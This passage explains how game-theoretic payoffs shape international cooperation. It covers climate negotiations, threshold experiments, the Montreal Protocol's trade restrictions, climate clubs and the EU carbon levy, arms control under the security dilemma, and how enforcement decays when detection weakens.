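Only the rankings of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken, Concord and Harmony meet these conditions. Each of the two countries can have any of these five rankings, which gives 25 games. Deadlock is excluded because it breaks the first condition.

| Group | The two countries' rankings | Games | Stable outcome |
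|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Concord or Harmony for both, or for one with Stag Hunt for the other | 8 | Both abate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and relatives | Prisoner's Dilemma for both, or for one with Stag Hunt for the other | 3 | Both pollute |
| Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt for both | 1 | Both abate or both pollute |
| Chicken and relatives | Chicken for both, or for one with Concord or Harmony for the other | 5 | One abates |
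| "Unhappy" games | Prisoner's Dilemma for one, with Chicken, Concord or Harmony for the other | 6 | One abates |
| Cycle | Stag Hunt for one, Chicken for the other | 2 | None |

In the Chicken group, both countries will abate if each chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, though at least one could then gain by polluting. In the unhappy games, the same rule leaves one country polluting. DeCanio and Fremstad suggest that some of these games may describe talks between rich countries, for whom abating is always better, and developing countries that put growth first. If a payment or penalty made the polluting country prefer mutual abatement to polluting alone, four of the six unhappy games would become games without conflict. In the other two, the abating country ranks the outcomes as in Chicken and would be tempted to pollute, so its ranking would have to change in the same way.

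DeCanio and Fremstad argue that the main question is whether great powers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, which they call the Coordination Game. In both games, the worst result for a country is to abate while its rival pollutes. If governments care most about getting ahead of their rivals, each would most like to pollute while the other abates, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It becomes a Stag Hunt if they see a serious risk of catastrophe, because each then does best when both abate.

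The danger of climate disruption leads to a Stag Hunt rather than Chicken because it resembles the pasture that one careless herder can ruin. In 2009 the United States produced 18% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy use, and China produced 25%. DeCanio and Fremstad argue that either country could eventually disrupt the climate alone, so neither can safely pollute while the other cuts its emissions.

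In a version of the game with many countries, abating pays better than polluting once enough others abate. A large population playing the Stag Hunt has the same kind of tipping point. Rewards for treaty members would lower the tipping point for abating.

What a country should do first depends on which game it is in. In a Stag Hunt, a major power that starts abating alone may encourage others to follow, but in Chicken, a country that announces it will abate whatever happens guarantees that the other country will pollute.

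This analysis doesn't measure how governments rank the outcomes. DeCanio and Fremstad think that twenty years of talks with little progress are evidence against the games without conflict, but slow progress is consistent with both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt in which nobody trusts the others. In a reply, *Modeling international climate change negotiations more responsibly*, Madani (2013) asked whether such simple models can give reliable policy advice.

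### A danger point that everyone can see

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether the fear of catastrophe can turn a dilemma into a coordination game. Four hundred students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to keep or spend on contributing up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

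A cheap chip cost its buyer €0.10 and returned only €0.05 to that player, although it brought the group €0.50. These payoffs alone would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15.

If the other nine members each contribute 15 chips, the tenth does better by spending €6 on 15 chips to reach the threshold than by spending nothing and losing €15. If nobody else contributes, one person can't reach the 150-chip threshold, so keeping the money is better. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, as the Stag Hunt does. Each player ends up €16.50 better off if everyone contributes 15 chips than if nobody contributes.

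In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips with equal probability, and a computerised wheel chose it after the players had contributed. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the usual return on the chip brings the total to €0.20. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma again, because an expensive chip costs €1, so no player gains by buying one, even though it brings the group of ten €2.

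In two further versions, the size of the loss was uncertain, and could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

| Version | Average contribution of the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Before choosing, players could propose a group target and make a non-binding pledge to contribute a certain amount. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one person contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets, but at least three quarters contributed less than they had pledged. This matches the experiments on promises, in which people also kept their word when they had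 a reason to.

How much uncertainty a group can tolerate depends on the payoffs. With the amounts in this experiment, an expensive chip would be worth its price to the buyer if the possible thresholds spanned fewer than about 16 chips instead of 100. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Even so, people in such experiments cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual harm, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

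This is strong evidence about payoffs, because the groups differed only in what they knew about the threshold and the loss, but it is much weaker evidence about governments. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026) reviews 165 sources and lists seven differences between such games and real climate policy. For example, in almost all the games people put money into a common pot or take it out, whereas climate policy requires them to stop doing something harmful. Many of the games also have a single threshold, while real damage varies over time and from place to place.

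### How the ozone treaty raised the cost of staying out

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that scientists are unlikely to remove the uncertainty about climate thresholds, so negotiators need another way to create a coordination game. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were cheap and useful in refrigerators, sprays, foams and electronics. A country that kept using them would still benefit when other countries cut back.

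Members of the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-members, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes. They banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that followed the same limits could be exempt. Others risked losing access to the chemicals altogether, while members could phase them out in stages.

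A simple model with 100 equal countries shows why membership mattered. In the model, giving up CFCs lowers each country's payoff by 3, and a trade ban between two countries lowers each one's payoff by 0.1.

| Other countries that are members | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 9.9 |
| 65 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 8 | 4.9 |

A country that joins loses its trade with every country still outside, so those that join late lose very little. The tipping point is about 65 members, and it would fall to 50 if a fund paid the full cost of giving up CFCs. It can't fall further without a direct reward for joining, because the trade ban hurts both sides equally.

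Real countries differ in size, so the treaty didn't need 65 of them to begin. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified it at first, including all the major producers. Membership became universal in 2009.

South Korea's case shows how the treaty put pressure on countries that had not joined. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards. The treaty allowed for a future ban on goods made with CFCs, which threatened South Korea's access to American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, experts advised members not to introduce the ban, partly because nobody could detect whether a factory had used CFCs to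 clean electronics. The threat may therefore have worked even though members could not have carried it out.

Trade restrictions weren't enough to persuade India and China, which together had almost 40% of the world's population, to join. Both made it clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million once India and China joined. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons almost doubled in China and almost tripled in India. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, described the extra ten years as a source of instability.

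#### Was it the trade restrictions?

The OECD concludes that the restrictions and the fund together gave countries a strong reason to join, but that nobody can separate their effects. Cheap substitutes offer another explanation. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in 1986 that alternatives could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives. The substitutes turned out to be better and cheaper than industry had predicted. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade as technology changed quickly (Dugoua, 2021). But the treaty may have encouraged companies to invest in substitutes, so the two explanations are compatible.

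DeCanio and Fremstad suggest that the United States and others may have thought ozone loss so harmful that cutting CFCs was their dominant strategy. If so, they needed no pressure, and the trade restrictions would have mattered mainly for countries like South Korea. The threat of restrictions worked only because the members controlled the largest markets. There is good evidence that payoffs changed what governments did, but only weak evidence about how much the trade restrictions contributed.

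### Climate clubs and the European carbon levy

Several proposals would use trade in a similar way to fight climate change. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club* whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, low tariffs could hold a large club together if the carbon price was modest, but not if it was very high.

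The Climate Club that the G7 governments founded in 2022 has the same name but does not penalize countries that stay out. Its members cooperate on cleaner industry.

The European Union's carbon border levy charges importers for the emissions from making certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. This gives foreign governments a reason to charge their own producers for emissions, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to Europe.

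| Scheme | What an outsider loses | Does the loss grow as more countries join? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the chemicals and some products | Yes | Every country has joined |
| Nordhaus's club | A tariff on all its exports to members | Yes | Proposal only |
| G7 Climate Club | Nothing | No | In operation |
| European levy | A charge on certain goods sold to Europe | Only if others adopt similar levies | Applies to imports since January 2026 |

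The levy changes payoffs less than a club would. If a country sells a tenth of its steel to Europe, the levy affects only that tenth, and the country may be able to send its cleanest steel there and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge will also rise slowly until 2034, as European producers lose the free emission allowances they now receive. The British government plans a similar levy from 2027, and each new levy makes it more expensive for exporters to ignore carbon prices.

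It is too early to judge the results. Under rules the EU adopted in 2025, importers can't buy the certificates they need for their 2026 imports until February 2027. Turkey, which exports steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. The law is consistent with the incentive, but Turkey had other reasons to align its rules with Europe's.

Even a strong club depends on trust. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to climate cooperation creates at best a coordination game, in which each country must still expect enough others to take part. Barrett also doubts that governments would believe a threat of severe trade restrictions over climate, or accept it as legitimate. CFCs were in a limited range of products, whereas making almost anything releases carbon, so carrying out the threat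 would cost members much more. Barrett recommends separate agreements for different gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it best.

### Arms control: when do states want an agreement?

Rival states face a similar problem with weapons. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a state that arms itself for safety can make its neighbours less safe, so that they arm too. He identified five changes that would make such states more likely to cooperate. Four are changes to the payoffs: greater gains from mutual restraint (R), smaller gains from exploiting the other side (T), greater harm to both sides from an arms race (P) and less harm to a state that is exploited (S). The fifth is greater confidence on each side that the other will cooperate.

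Jervis argued that these payoffs depend heavily on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Suppose two states face the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Better fortifications, or missiles that would survive a first strike, might reduce the gain from attacking an unprepared rival from 5 to 2.5 and raise the victim's payoff from 0 to 0.8. The game is then a Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of about 29%. This change doesn't require a treaty or friendlier states.

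It also matters whether a state can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, a peaceful neighbour can protect itself without causing alarm, and an aggressor will reveal its intentions by what it buys. The danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and the weapons look the same.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the truth. Before the First World War, European governments thought that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. Trench warfare soon showed that defence was stronger, but the governments had already acted on the payoffs they imagined. This supports Jervis's argument, though historians also explain the war by alliances, domestic politics and Germany's ambitions, and we can't test whether better-informed generals would have changed the outcome.

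#### When neither side wants a treaty

All of this assumes that both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), advised scholars who see conflict to consider Deadlock, a game in which both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, before asking why states failed to achieve a shared goal. Suppose two states value a new weapon so much that each gets 3 if both build it and 2 if neither does. Better monitoring can remove the fear that the other side will cheat, but even if perfect inspections guaranteed that both kept a ban, neither state would sign because each would get 2 instead of 3.

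States in Deadlock may still negotiate, and their arguments about inspection can hide the fact that neither wants an agreement. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviets proposed banning production but allowing tests, which would have let them catch up with American technology. The 1972 agreement did not ban these missiles, and both countries built thousands of warheads for them. Many historians think neither government wanted a ban at the time.

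The evidence is weakest in arms control. Researchers usually infer what states wanted from what they did, so they can easily label a failed negotiation Deadlock and a successful one a solved Prisoner's Dilemma. Records of private discussions can provide a separate check, but they often appear decades later. Governments also disagree internally. For example, an army may want a weapon that the finance ministry would give up.

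### How a repaired game decays

Fines, trade bans and inspections work only while someone can detect defectors and is willing to act. Suppose a village fines each overgrazer it catches 4, and the chance of getting caught gradually falls. The table shows the resulting game for the greed-heavy payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the fear-heavy payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0.

| Chance of getting caught | Average fine | Greed-heavy village | Fear-heavy village |
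|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | Concord | Concord |
| 40% | 1.6 | Chicken, with 60% cooperating | Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of 40% |
| 30% | 1.2 | Chicken, with 20% cooperating | Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of 80% |
| 20% | 0.8 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma |

In the greed-heavy village, overgrazing begins as soon as the chance of getting caught falls below 50%, so the villagers get an early warning. In the fear-heavy village, everyone may keep cooperating until the chance falls to 25%, and then stop almost at once. An official there who saw no offences might conclude that the inspections were unnecessary and cut them further.

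The ozone treaty has faced this problem twice. In the 1990s, smugglers disguised new CFCs as recycled ones, which countries could still trade legally, so in 1997 members agreed to license all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although official figures showed almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up their inspections, and emissions soon fell. The timing is fairly good evidence that detection matters, since the treaty's rules stayed the same throughout. But it doesn't show whether emissions fell because factories feared fines or because the Chinese government wanted to avoid embarrassment.

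Compliance can also weaken without any country breaking a rule. Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo studied regional trade agreements among countries that had cut ozone-depleting substances by more than the treaty required. That extra margin shrank after agreements without ozone provisions, but agreements with such provisions prevented the decline.

The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. As in the village, violations had become harder to detect before the agreement ended, but relations between the two governments were also collapsing. That collapse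 was at least partly why inspections were lost, so the case is poor evidence that weaker monitoring caused the treaty to end.
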